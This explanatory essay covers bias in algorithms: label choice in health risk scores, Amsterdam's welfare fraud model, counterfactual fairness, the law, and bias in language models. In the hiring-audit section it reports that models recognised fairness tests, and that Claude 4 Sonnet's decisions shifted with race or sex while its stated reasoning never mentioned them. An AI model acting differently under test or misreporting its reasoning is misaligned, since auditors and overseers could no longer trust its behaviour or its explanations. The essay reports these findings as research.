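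Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on two-thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. The models did not use race and differed only in the label they were trained to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up.

The study's better-known figure is that fixing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The simulation used the patients' actual health, which no hospital knows in advance, so the rise from 14.1% to 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label could achieve in practice.

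Doctors made the final decisions about most patients, so they could have corrected the scores. The researchers compared actual enrolment with several simulated rules that filled the same number of places:

| How the places were filled | Black share |
|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
| Sickest by prediction among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |
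| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% |
| Worst predicted health | 29.2% |

The paper concludes that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. This may overstate their effect, because by the paper's own statistical test, the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% could easily be due to chance.

The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. Later research has looked for more systematic ways to choose labels and features. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a method called AEquity on the same problem. Using a sample of only 1,024 patients, half of them Black, AEquity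 identified which of three available labels would produce the least bias. However, the method can only compare labels that someone has already collected.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) uses the same case to study how the choice of features affects which patients a system selects. Some features predict the label without predicting what the hospital cares about. A long journey to the clinic, for example, may lower a patient's costs without making her healthier. A model trained on cost will treat the journey as a sign of low need, so removing that feature could make the model worse at predicting cost but better at finding sick people.

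The new label worked so well partly because the programme helps the sick. Black patients in the study were sicker on average, quite possibly because of injustice, so the programme will give them more help if it measures sickness correctly. A lender that switches from predicting loan officers' approvals to predicting repayment also gets a more accurate label, but it will still refuse people whom past exclusion left unable to repay.

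### Asking patients instead of doctors

The hospital could find a better label elsewhere in its files. In other cases the experts' judgments are the problem, and a developer needs a label that doesn't depend on them. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays, usually on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients report more pain than white patients with the same grade. Earlier research had therefore pointed to causes outside the knee, such as stress.

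In 2021 Emma Pierson and colleagues tested another explanation, that the grades missed something inside the knee. A neural network trained to predict the radiologists' grades would have missed it too, so the team trained one to predict, from the X-ray alone, how much pain the patient had reported in that knee. They trained it on 25,049 X-ray observations of 2,877 patients and tested it on 11,320 observations of 1,295 others.

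Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. Comparing only knees that radiologists gave the same grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, so the grades accounted for 9% of it. Comparing only knees for which the network predicted the same pain from the X-ray reduced the gap to 6.1 points, so its predictions accounted for 43%. The predictions also accounted for more of the gaps in pain by income and education than the grades did.

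The new label would be biased if some groups describe the same pain as worse. The design gives some protection against this, because the network's only input was the knee image and it could not learn a difference in reporting that left no trace there. It might still have inferred a patient's race from the image and predicted more pain on that basis, but that could not explain why it also predicted pain better than the grades did within each racial group.

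The new label worked better when the training data were diverse. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, the network accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse samples accounted for 4.9 times as much on average. So correcting the reflective bias in the grades depended partly on good sampling, which is a remedy for procedural bias.

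Surgeons are more likely to replace a knee with a high grade, so the researchers simulated a rule that used the network's score instead. The share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%, although the total number of knees counted as severely arthritic stayed the same. The researchers did not test whether those patients would benefit from surgery, and they could not say which features of the knee the network had used. The network's predictions explained only 16% of the variation in pain between individuals, compared with 10% for the grades. These results are good evidence that the grades leave out something physical, but they are not enough to decide who should have an operation.

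*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (2022) describes the study as novel because the researchers built their algorithm specifically to remedy a disparity. Its success depended on people who could report what the experts were trying to judge. A medical school has no equally direct source of information about how an applicant will perform as a doctor. A substitute label may also introduce a different bias. After the protests over Britain's exam algorithm in 2020, officials used teachers' predicted grades instead, but Wachter and colleagues note that teachers' assessments may also reflect racial and gender bias.

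### Imagining the same person in another group

If injustice really did make people worse off, no better measurement of their present condition will remove its effect. Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to remove it by calculation. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Let *Ŷ*(*a*) be the system's prediction for someone in group *a*, and *Ŷ*(*b*) the prediction it would have made if that same person had been in group *b*. For everyone with features *x* in group *a*, and for every possible prediction *y*, the definition requires

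*P*(*Ŷ*(*a*) = *y* | *x*, *a*) = *P*(*Ŷ*(*b*) = *y* | *x*, *a*)

This is stricter than deleting group membership from the data, because a person's other features might also have been different if they had belonged to the other group. To work out how, the developer needs a causal model, which consists of a diagram with arrows showing what affects what and a set of equations.

Suppose an applicant's test mark equals her aptitude plus the effect of her school, and better schools give everyone in group A ten extra points. An applicant from group B has a mark of 75. The developer uses the model to infer that her aptitude is 75, then changes her group to A and recalculates her mark, which becomes 85. A system that relies on marks would treat her differently in the two cases, so it is not counterfactually fair. Relying on inferred aptitude instead would make the system counterfactually fair, because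 her aptitude is 75 in both cases. The system would then rate her above an applicant from group A who also scored 75, because his aptitude is only 65.

The ten points in the example came from the causal model and could not have been worked out from the marks alone. Kusner and Loftus (2020) say in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that many different causal models can fit the same data, so developers also need experiments, expert knowledge and explicit assumptions. They recommend testing how much the conclusions change under different assumptions about things nobody observed. If better schools actually gave group A only four points, the correction would favour group B by six.

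The definition can also permit a proxy for the protected attribute. In one of Kusner and Loftus's examples, an applicant's country affects their religion, and both affect whether they get a visa. They observe that an algorithm using only the applicant's type of work would be counterfactually fair with regard to religion. An algorithm that used country would also be fair in this sense, because changing someone's religion in this model does not change where they come from. Such an algorithm could turn away nearly everyone of one faith by refusing applicants from a few countries.

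Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann doubt that anyone can separate a protected trait from its correlates, so they also object to the idea that one can switch a person's race or sex and trace the effects. In the earlier hiring example, a developer might ask how the software would have scored a graduate of a women's college had she been a man. The developer must then choose a different college for this imaginary man. If he attends the most similar mixed college, the comparison reveals a penalty for having attended a women's college. If he also has the encouragement, friends and hobbies typical of men who study computer science, he is hardly the same applicant. The hiring data don't determine which man is the right comparison.

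Kusner and Loftus nearly concede this for the hardest cases. They call it a warning sign when a trait such as ethnic origin influences nearly everything in the diagram, and say that an algorithm would then only cover up a system that needs fundamental change. They also accept that experiments that change one detail, such as the name on a medical file, can underestimate discrimination. The method is therefore most convincing for narrow questions, such as whether a name affects a decision. For broader questions, a developer has to decide which differences between the groups count as effects of injustice. More elaborate versions of the method make that choice explicit by letting the developer block some causal paths and keep others. A causal model can show other people the developer's assumptions, but it cannot show that those assumptions are right.

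### Amsterdam's welfare model

Between 2019 and 2023 Amsterdam tried to build a fair algorithm, called Smart Check, for checking welfare applications. The Netherlands had reason to be careful, because a national algorithm had helped produce false accusations of fraud against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw published an investigation of Smart Check in June 2025, using code and test results the city had given them. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the analysis, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story of the project.

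Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit people at home. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworkers' screening, reduce the number of investigations and ensure that a larger share were justified. It scored applications on 15 features, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out nationality, sex and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, labelled by whether the application had been "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation.

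The city wanted innocent people in every group to run a similar risk of investigation. It chose to equalise the "false positive share", the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
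| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests a bias against Dutch ones. The rows conflict because the base rates differ. The figures imply that investigators had judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones worth investigating.

The city's measure could not show whether the investigators' judgments were fair. A model that matched every one of their verdicts would have passed, because by the investigators' standard it would have wrongly flagged nobody. The measure is therefore bias-preserving by Wachter and colleagues' test. If investigators had been quicker to find fault with migrants' paperwork, the city would have counted the extra flags as correct.

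The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data. Among applications that investigators had found worth investigating, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western nationalities. It did the opposite for the rest. This weakened the link between nationality and the label, and the two groups' false positive shares became almost equal. However, the gap in how often a flag was wrong grew, and so did the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked. The impossibility result only rules out closing all the gaps at once, and a more accurate model can sometimes narrow several together, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the result when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

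The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, whereas the original model had wrongly flagged men more often.

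The failure arose partly because more than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. This made the model's cut-off too low for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports finds the reversal harder to explain. Chance may have contributed. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a gap of 22% would mean that it wrongly flagged about 26 more women than men. A model that treated the sexes equally would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 8% of the time.

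In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project manager had wanted another year or so to improve the model, but accepted that the city could not say for certain that it did not discriminate. The city went back to using caseworkers, although its tests had found that they too were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, and nobody had tried to correct their bias in the same way.

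The strongest opposition had come from the Participation Council, a body of benefit recipients and their advocates. Its members persuaded the city to drop features such as age, but in March 2022 they called for an end to the experiment. They argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, doubted that reweighting by nationality would protect groups such as migrant women. He proposed that the city instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied for it.

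### Who may choose the target

De Zwart's proposal shows how much depends on a choice that officials made before any data scientist began work. Ben Green would widen that choice further. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), he distinguishes "formal" fairness, which concerns only how a decision treats the people being judged, from "substantive" fairness, which concerns whether an algorithm helps reduce social hierarchies. A college that judges all applicants by the same grades is formally fair, even if unequal schools produced the grades.

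Green recommends reducing the inequalities that exist before a decision and the harm to people the decision disadvantages. In Amsterdam, reducing the harm might have meant replacing home visits with a phone call to correct the paperwork, and unequal rates of wrongful flags would then have mattered much less. Green describes this approach as an escape from the impossibility result. The fairness measures still conflict, but the conflict has less serious consequences. However, decision-makers may lack the power to do what Green recommends. A city can make its investigations less intrusive, but a lender can't fix unequal schooling, and it still has to decide on today's applications.

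In *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?*, Xiang (2024) is more optimistic about changing the system itself. Xiang, who leads work on AI ethics at Sony, compares AI to a mirror that reflects patterns in society. Diverse data keep the mirror from distorting, but an accurate reflection may still be ugly. The people who made the system have more control over it than over society, and Xiang thinks they have a stronger duty to correct it.

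Critics often object that such corrections make a system less accurate. Xiang replies that every model is already an inaccurate approximation of reality, so developers should see a correction as removing errors in a direction that favours equity. The health study supports this reply. The patients whom the cost model ranked highest accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for those whom the illness model ranked highest. The illness model was worse at predicting cost, but cost was the wrong thing to predict. The reply doesn't work for the bank, because its records of savings and repayment were correct. Raising some applicants' estimated chance of repaying would only make those estimates wrong.

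Xiang has a better answer for cases like the bank's: separate prediction from decision. Someone who only wants to predict who will be rearrested has little reason to correct for society's biases, but a judge deciding whom to detain also has to make a moral choice. The bank could likewise decide to accept more risk for some applicants without distorting its estimates. Its shareholders would then bear an openly stated cost.

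Another objection is that changing the outcome for a group means treating individuals unequally. If a school lowers its cut-off for women, a man just below the old cut-off can complain that a woman with the same score got an interview. Xiang traces this dispute to two views of discrimination law. On the "anticlassification" view, the law should forbid treating people differently because of race or sex. On the "antisubordination" view, it should dismantle the effects of past discrimination, which may require taking race or sex into account. Xiang thinks algorithms make the anticlassification view harder to defend, because a system without data on race can still reproduce racial inequality through proxies.

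The man's complaint is much weaker against a change of label. The illness model applied one rule to everybody and did not use race. A white patient who lost a place to a sicker Black patient could object only that the programme should have gone to expensive patients instead of ill ones. Where a better label exists, using it is therefore easier to defend than setting separate cut-offs.

Who should make the choice remains an open question. In Amsterdam, the officials made it. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the elected city council, complained that the council learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin. The computer scientist Elissa Redmiles argues that such systems work only if people accept them, and some researchers want the people most affected to have a greater say. The Participation Council could give its views but could not veto the project. Its members asked whether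 the city should score applicants at all, a question that none of the city's fairness tests addressed.

### What the law allows and demands

European Union law prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. According to Wachter and colleagues, some of the tests that European courts use to detect such a disadvantage amount to demographic parity, although the courts don't insist on exactly equal rates. They argue that if an organisation uses a bias-preserving measure where inequality is already well established, claimants have initial evidence of discrimination, and the organisation would then have to justify its use of the measure. They therefore recommend bias-transforming measures. This was their reading of the law's purpose in 2021, and they acknowledged that there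 was then no clear general duty to prevent inequality in advance. EU law does permit some positive action for disadvantaged groups.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets data requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Developers must examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Developers may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The article does not specify which label to predict or which measure to equalise, so a developer could comply while using a representative and accurate record of an unjust world, provided that using it did not lead to unlawful discrimination. In November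 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026.

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, which is using a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. Regulators have long used a rule of thumb for disparate impact in hiring, under which an employer that hires 25% of the most successful group's applicants should hire at least 20% of every other group's. But the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores or set different cut-offs by race or sex, which rules out the most direct way of meeting that standard. In 2023 the Supreme Court struck down the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Xiang expects that courts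 following the same reasoning could find many technical methods of reducing bias illegal.

The federal government has since retreated from disparate-impact liability as well. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at eliminating it "to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The order could not repeal the statute that makes employers liable for disparate impact, so workers can still sue, and states can enforce their own laws. An employer that replaces a biased label with a more accurate one, and keeps race and sex out of its decisions, probably runs less legal risk than one that sets separate cut-offs for different groups. But a rejected applicant might still argue that the employer chose the new label to change the racial mix of its staff.

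## Bias that language models inherit from text

Text records human judgments, and a language model trained on it learns how writers connect groups of people with jobs, traits and crimes. Post-training then affects how much of this appears in the model's answers. Little of it now appears in the decisions that researchers test most often. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked the models to judge job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients from files that were identical except for the names. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference.

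Stereotypes are still easy to find in other ways. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) gave ten large language models (LLMs) short sentences in a child's spelling and asked for a possible writer's name, age and gender. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 gave the stereotyped answer about nine times in ten, such as a girl for a sentence about a doll and a boy for one about a Superman figure. A model can make that guess only if it has learned the association, though the guess may be sensible when nothing else is known about the writer.

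### How associations in text become associations in a model

Word embeddings, an older and simpler technology, show how this learning happens. An embedding represents each word as a list of a few hundred numbers, which act as coordinates for a point in space. Training puts words close together if they tend to appear near similar words. If writers often use "nurse" near "she" and "engineer" near "he", the points for "nurse" and "she" end up closer together, although nobody programmed that association. Modern language models compute a new list of numbers for each word in each sentence, but they learn from the same kind of pattern.

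Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, found a way to measure such associations. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words by pressing keys and respond faster when two categories seem to them to belong together. The researchers replaced speed with closeness between words. For a word *w*, they calculated

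*s*(*w*) = average similarity of *w* to pleasant words − average similarity of *w* to unpleasant words

If "rose" has an average similarity of 0.30 to words like "love" and 0.10 to words like "filth", its score is the difference, 0.20. If "wasp" has 0.10 and 0.25, its score is −0.15. The researchers averaged these scores separately for 25 flowers and 25 insects. They then divided the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation of all 50 scores. The result can be at most 2, and for flowers and insects it was 1.50.

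In a word embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text, names common among white Americans were closer to pleasant words than names common among Black Americans were, with an effect size of 1.41. Women's names were closer to words about family and men's names to words about careers, with an effect size of 1.81. Researchers also scored the names of 50 occupations by how strongly the embedding associated them with women. The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in each job in American statistics for 2015.

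The embedding was largely right about who does which job, so to that extent the text was an accurate record, perhaps of an unjust world. Its association of Black Americans' names with unpleasantness is simply prejudice, because no fact about Black Americans would make their names unpleasant. The same training produced both kinds of association, and the formula measures both in the same way. The researchers concluded that people can recognise prejudice only by its harmful consequences, so no algorithm can remove it without guidance from people who know the society. Even an accurate association can mislead about an individual. If nine in ten nurses are women, that is no evidence that a man with a nursing degree would be bad at the job.

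Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* in *Science* in 2017. The draft's title had included the word "necessarily", which they dropped for publication. Whether a model has to keep such biases depends on whether someone can remove them.

### Why removing a bias can leave most of it in place

In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a way to remove gender bias from word embeddings. They found the direction that separates words like "he" from words like "she", and set every word's position along it to zero, except for words such as "mother" that are about gender by definition. Afterwards "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he".

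*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that much of the pattern remained. Suppose two numbers describe each word, one for its position along the gender direction and one for its position on everything else.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | (−0.5, 0.7) | (0, 0.7) |
| Receptionist | (−0.4, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) |
| Captain | (0.5, −0.6) | (0, −0.6) |

After the correction, the first number no longer indicates a word's gender leaning, but "nurse" and "receptionist" are still close together and "captain" is still far from them. Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that had leaned most towards each sex and used a standard program to sort all 1,000 into two clusters. Before the correction, the clusters matched the words' original gender leanings 99.9% of the time. Afterwards, they still matched 92.5% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. A second method, designed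 to keep gender out of most of the embedding during training, reduced the match from 100% to 85.6%.

This is the proxy problem again, with words in place of postcodes. A program that screens CVs could learn from biased decisions to penalise a few words typical of women's CVs, then extend the penalty to similar words, without using the word "she". Gonen and Goldberg did not build such a program, and some of the grouping they found is harmless. For example, nurses and receptionists both deal with the public, and an embedding that did not capture this would be less useful. Their experiments therefore show that the information survives, but they do not measure how much harm it does.

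### Favourable statements and harsh judgments

Post-training can also hide a bias without removing it. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 12 versions of five models, the newest of which was GPT-4. It paired 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect associated with Black Americans, with translations into standard American English. In one tweet about bad dreams, "they be feelin too real" became "they feel too real". Without mentioning race, the researchers then measured which adjectives each model was likely to use to describe a person who would say each version.

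When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 associated them most strongly with the adjectives "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". It associated speakers of African American English most strongly with "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Across the models, the adjectives for speakers of the dialect most resembled those white American students chose for Black people in a 1933 study, and were on average even less favourable.

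African American English also affected the models' decisions. The models linked its speakers less with jobs such as professor or economist and more with jobs such as cook or guard. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 22.8% when it was in standard English. No court would decide a case from a tweet, so the size of these gaps is a poor guide to real use. But since the matched tweets had the same meaning, the experiment is good evidence that dialect alone can change a model's judgment.

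To see what post-training contributed, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had been trained on human ratings of its answers. On a scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives the models associated with African Americans improved from −0.22 to 1.05. The adjectives associated with speakers of the dialect barely improved, from −1.15 to −1.03, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that developers and raters recognise open racism and train it away, but don't notice prejudice against a way of speaking. Larger models were better at processing the dialect but showed more prejudice against its speakers.

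Later research points to further causes. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that the filters developers use to clean web text remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, which makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. It also cites evidence that reward models, which score answers during post-training, often score standard English higher. The shortage of examples is a sampling problem, so it can cause procedural bias, and better sampling might help. A reward model that has learned to score the dialect lower passes on a judgment against it, which more examples would not correct.

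Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, repeated the test with Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. They asked the models to rate the same pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models were still biased, and much more so when they saw both versions together than when they rated each alone. Telling the model which dialect it was reading also increased the bias. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting Hofmann's results, but Hofmann's team asked about African Americans, a question that post-training covers thoroughly, while Kondapally's team named a dialect.

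They also tried to remedy this by training a model to give both versions of a tweet the score it had given the standard English one. This reduced the gap on several traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but not consistently when it compared them. None of the three models was among the most capable in 2026, so newer ones may do better.

### Associations in models that pass explicit tests

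*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) found a similar split without using dialect. GPT-4 did very well on standard bias tests. For example, when a question about people gave too little information to answer, it correctly said so 98% of the time. The researchers then gave GPT-4 and seven other models a list of words and asked them to write one of two names or group labels after each.

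Bai and colleagues score bias on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose a model has to label seven arts subjects and seven sciences "girl" or "boy". If it gives "girl" to five of the arts subjects and "boy" to five of the sciences, it scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. Random answers would average 0, and a perfectly stereotyped set would score 1. In one typical answer, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found biased associations on 19 of the 21 topics they tested, which concerned race, gender, religion and health. Not all of these biases ran against the disadvantaged group, since the models leaned towards gay people on sexual orientation.

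The researchers also asked the models to make decisions. For example, a model would write short profiles of a Black candidate and a white candidate, then recommend one for a job as an executive and the other for a job as a secretary. GPT-4 more often recommended the Black candidate for the secretary job. The decisions were less biased than the word lists, but they still showed bias on 19 stereotypes.

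Both tasks push the model towards a stereotype. A list of words with two labels looks like a sorting puzzle, and the obvious solution is the familiar pairing. "Black" and "white" also have meanings unrelated to people. The results show that the models have learned the stereotypes and will use them when nothing else distinguishes the options, but they don't show that the models would treat a real applicant unfairly.

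In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) ran the word test on newer models, using 15 of the stereotypes. They compared the models' ordinary answers with their answers after reasoning (working through intermediate steps).

| Model | Average score without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
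| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning removed more than two-thirds of the bias in the GPT and Claude models and almost none in the other two. (The GPT comparison is between two different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole drop.) Apsel and Jones then tested associations unrelated to social groups. The word "cause", for example, is neutral but usually appears near words for bad things, such as "damage" or "illness". Reasoning did not weaken these associations, which suggests that it does not generally reduce a model's reliance on patterns in text. More likely, post-training discouraged social stereotypes, and reasoning gives this training more chance to affect the answer. Differences in post-training could then explain why the developers' models responded so differently to reasoning.

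Some high scores on such tests reflect knowledge as well as prejudice. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) reports a word test in which models could assign Dutch street language to names typical of people with or without a migration background. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.80, the strongest results of the models tested. But a multiethnolect is by definition a way of speaking that developed among people of several ethnic backgrounds, and a model that had learned this would get a high score even without prejudice against the speakers.

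An association is harder to defend when it affects an answer to which it is irrelevant. *Guilt by Association* (2026) tested nine models on sentences about a person that mentioned something stereotypically female, such as a hobby, without connecting the person to it. The models said the person was female 34.8% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a neutral sentence. On average, an incidental mention had 73% of the effect of saying that the person was actively involved.

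### Hiring audits

Economists have long tested employers by sending them identical applications under different names. In the largest American experiment, which used more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names reduced the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the same kind of test on 14 language models. Each model was given 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typically white or typically Black, and answered yes or no to whether each applicant should get a telephone interview.

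| Model | Released | Callback rate for white names minus rate for Black names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (could be chance) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (could be chance) |

GPT-3.5 gave both applicants in a pair the same answer about 94% of the time. It chose only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a difference of 510, or 2.12% of all pairs. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, although two of those results were weak, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

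Gao and colleagues think that models first copied the hiring bias in their training text, that post-training then overcorrected it, and that better post-training is now bringing the gap to zero. The figures fit this account, but only one of the 14 models dates from before 2024, and the researchers did not compare any model before and after post-training.

The direction of the bias also depends on the question, so a model could recommend more women for interview and still suggest paying them less. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs and asked five mostly older models what salary the candidate would earn. Every model gave higher estimates for the male versions, by between 1% and 2.8%. However, the researchers had also described the men with words like "decisive" and the women with words like "empathetic". They tested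 the effect of these adjectives separately from that of names, titles and pronouns on a smaller set of 300 CVs. Where the names, titles and pronouns had a clear effect, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap, and the adjectives accounted for the rest.

Vohra and Ravikiran tried to find out how much the tests themselves cause such differences. When they showed models the same application under four names, each associated with a different racial group, the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. But the models also gave equal ranks to identical applications that differed only in a hobby, so we can't tell from the ties whether race affects their rankings.

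The researchers therefore disguised the comparison by giving the four candidates CVs of different quality and rotating the names so that each group had each quality equally often. The models then mentioned fairness tests only 2% of the time. In hiring, the results still ruled out an average penalty for Black applicants of more than about a twentieth of a place in a ranking of four. The results for lending and medical triage were less precise, so a larger penalty is possible there. Being listed first improved average rank by about a tenth of a place, at least as much as any effect of race or sex that they measured.

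This audit is the best evidence here that current models treat identical applicants alike, because the models had little sign that anyone was testing them. But it covers only names, which developers have known about as a test for years, and it does not show that the prejudice against dialect has gone. The companies' own reports add little. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the models respond to prompts about bias much as the company's earlier models did, which is only as reassuring as the earlier results.

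### How realistic details brought bias back

Vohra and Ravikiran also used short, simple prompts, and an earlier experiment suggests that this can affect the results. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first gave models such as GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash a simple hiring task with instructions not to discriminate, and the models showed almost no bias. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates now differed by up to 12 percentage points, even though the instructions not to discriminate were still in place. In every case the models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

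The effect was hard to predict. When the prompt included a description of the company Meta, the three commercial models favoured Black candidates by six to nine points if they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when they explained their reasoning first, and came back when they were also told to select only the top 10%. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description were responsible, but deleting those phrases did not remove the gap. They also examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

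Nobody chose the size of this preference, and it varied with details such as the text of a careers page. It also applied without the employer's knowledge and despite its instructions. Some people might still welcome it because it favors groups that employers have treated badly, but an employer that wanted to compensate for past exclusion could do so openly, with a rule that applicants could see and challenge.

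Karvonen and Marks then changed the models from inside. As a language model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and took the difference between the averages as the direction that represents race. They did the same for sex. If **v** is an activation, **u** is the direction (scaled to length 1) and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along it, the corrected activation is

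**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*) **u**

For example, if the average position along the direction is 4 for one group and 10 for the other, the midpoint is 7. The formula moves every activation to 7 along that direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers applied this to every word at every layer of four models whose internal workings are open to outsiders. In the realistic tests, the gaps usually fell below one point and never exceeded 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

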